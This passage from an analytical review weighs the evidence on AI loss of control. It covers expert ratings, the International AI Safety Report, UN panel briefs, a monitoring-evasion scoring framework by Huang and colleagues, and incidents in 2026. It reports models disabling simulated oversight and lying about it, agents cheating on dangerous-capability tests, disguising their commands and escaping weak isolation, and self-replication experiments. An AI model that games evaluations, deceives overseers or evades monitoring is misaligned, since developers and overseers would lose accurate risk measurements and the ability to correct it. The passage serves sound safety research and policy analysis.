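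A single flawed study is enough for a positive rating. Uuk and colleagues admit that the only study behind the rating for goal misgeneralisation may not have measured it. Under stricter scoring, only deception would remain weakly plausible, while more generous scoring would make both deception and agency highly plausible.

Uuk and colleagues argue that realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. Nobody should release an AI system to find out whether people can recapture it. But this explains only part of the weakness of the evidence, because under their own rules a study can earn the highest rating without being fully realistic, as the one with the negative result did. Many of the other studies gave a model a goal but no harmless way to achieve it. In such a setting, a wish to survive is hard to distinguish from role-play or obedience to instructions.

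The review by Uuk and colleagues rates situational awareness as weakly implausible, which also seems to conflict with the International AI Safety Report. In that report, Bengio and colleagues conclude that leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. The two differ partly because Uuk and colleagues don't count it as self-knowledge when a model recognises a published test from having seen the questions in training. This distinction may hardly matter for safety, because if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the results are misleading however it recognised the test.

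### Three other assessments

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts, found early signs of the abilities AI systems would need to escape human control, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But agents lost track of long tasks, and models that misbehaved usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Loss of control would require a system to combine many abilities over a long period in the real world.

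Bengio also co-chairs a UN panel of 40 experts, so its conclusions are not fully independent of his report's. The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July, warns that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. This is true, but the lack of a guarantee is little evidence of how likely a disaster is. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* reports that the panel's first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027.

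In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the Hugging Face attack, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The summary on its web page gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's definition of loss of control is broader than the one in Bengio's February report because it doesn't require that control be hard to regain.

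The brief's most important argument, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, is that misalignment differs from ordinary error. A more capable system should make fewer mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge or skill, but if it has the wrong goal, it may pursue that goal more effectively. The panel thinks the July attack was a case of misalignment.

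In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel's explanation turns a company's failure into a technical mystery and draws attention away from corporate liability. But the panel acknowledges that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the two explanations are compatible, because weak isolation can explain how the agents got out but not why they tried to cheat on the tests.

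A study published in November tries to predict loss of control before it happens. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models on 29 tasks and combined the results into one score:

score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × ability to evade monitoring

The score multiplies three factors, so one low factor keeps it low. A model with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.081, while a model with 0.5 on all three scores 0.125. The formula leaves out opportunity, such as access to a power grid or a bank account, so a model gets the same score whatever it can access.

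The team then ran 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful aim while another model monitored it. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the aim and the monitor missed it. The models' scores correlated with their average failure rates at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. GPT-5.2 failed less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro, and Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in evading monitoring.

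This suggests capability alone is a poor guide to the danger. But the team built the simulated cases from the same behaviours the score measures, so a strong correlation is less surprising than it looks. No one can yet check the score against a real loss of control, and Huang and colleagues say the risk has not fully materialised.

### Do the incidents of 2026 change these judgements?

Uuk and colleagues cover models only up to mid-2025, and Bengio and colleagues published their report five months before the attack on Hugging Face. AI systems have improved considerably since then. In July, the UN panel estimated that the complexity of tasks AI systems can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. At that rate, the complexity would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 to 4.8 in the nine months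 to November. The statement that agents can't work alone for long is therefore somewhat out of date, though nobody has shown an agent pursuing its own plan for months.

The incidents strengthen the evidence on reward hacking most. Uuk and colleagues' main doubt was whether it would appear outside artificial experimental conditions. The attack on Hugging Face was apparently part of an attempt to cheat on a test, and no researcher had set up the situation to see whether agents would cheat. The evidence on deception is also somewhat stronger, because some of the agents disguised their commands.

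Palisade's experiments might raise the rating for replication from "speculative" to "weakly plausible", because they would add a positive result when the other two studies are split. They would not justify a stronger rating, because the machines had weak defences and nobody tried to remove the copies.

The incidents provide much less evidence about whether people could permanently lose the ability to correct AI systems. Given the known damage, they all count as deviations on the Apollo team's scale. The agents did not prevent OpenAI from shutting them down. The closest they came to resistance was their contest with the administrator of the German wiki, who had no power to switch them off.

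The incidents may be more relevant to the corruption of AI development than to a takeover by force. The agents in July were trying to cheat on tests that OpenAI used to measure how dangerous its models were. They don't seem to have been protecting a goal or influencing later models, so this was not the sabotage that Hubinger describes. But a developer that relied on the results could still have misjudged its models.
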